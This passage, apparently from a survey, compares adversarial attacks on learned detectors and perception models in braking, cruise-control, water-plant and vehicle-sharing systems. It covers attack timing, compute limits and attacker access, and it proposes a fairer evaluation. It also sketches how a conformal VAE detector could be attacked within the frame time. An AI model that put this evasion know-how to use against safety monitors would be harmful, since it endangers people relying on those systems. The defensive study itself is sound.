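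The time limit rules out some current attacks. SHIFT takes about 0.2 seconds per 84-by-84-pixel image on a powerful graphics card, which is four times the braking system's period. This protection may not last, since distillation made DP-DQN much faster and could speed up attacks too. In the cruise-control study, an attack limited to five steps per image failed in 46.6% of runs, but one that carried its work over from image to image always succeeded. The time limit protects water plants even less. Jia and colleagues processed four days of readings in four to six hours on a laptop.

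The timing of an attack matters more than computing speed. Zhou and colleagues found that the same image changes caused a crash in every run when the attacker waited for a dangerous situation, but in only 3.5% of runs when the changes began at random times. A test with random starting frames, such as the one on the braking system, can therefore greatly underestimate the danger.

Every successful attack on a detector in this section was digital. A physical attack gives the attacker much less control over the camera image, and no sticker can erase a pedestrian from it. Zhou and colleagues note that an earlier physical attack on cruise control needed a large, conspicuous patch on the back of a truck. A pattern that must also keep a detector's score low works over an even narrower range of lighting, distances and camera angles.

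The attackers' access differed widely.

| Study | What the attacker alters | What the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | The whole image | The agent, its defences and the true scene |
| Zhou and colleagues | The part of the image showing the car ahead | The driving software |
| *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* | Data that the attacker's own vehicle shares | The perception model |
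| ud din and colleagues | One of three sensors | Normal recordings and live readings |
| Erba and colleagues | All sensors or a few | The whole detector, or only its general type |
| Jia and colleagues | Sensor and actuator data | The whole detector, and whether data pass the rules |

Erba and colleagues note that authenticating every sensor signal would eventually prevent their attack on the plant's network, but would impair normal operation somewhat. Authentication does not help when vehicles share perception data, because the attacker is a legitimate participant who sends false data under a valid identity.

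None of these six studies attacked a conformal VAE detector like the one on the braking system, which has no obvious protection against an attacker with digital access. The CUSUM allowance gives the attacker a known margin to work within. Time would be short, but not short enough to rule out an attack. One reconstruction took about 2 milliseconds in the 2021 study, and a gradient step usually takes about three times as long as a forward pass, which allows roughly eight steps per frame.

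A fair test would let the attacker choose when to start, limit the computing time to 50 milliseconds per frame, and connect the alarm to the brakes. It would count collisions instead of missed frames. Running the test twice, with and without the comparison against the speed sensor, would show how much protection comes from the generative model and how much from the speed sensor, which the attacker cannot reach.
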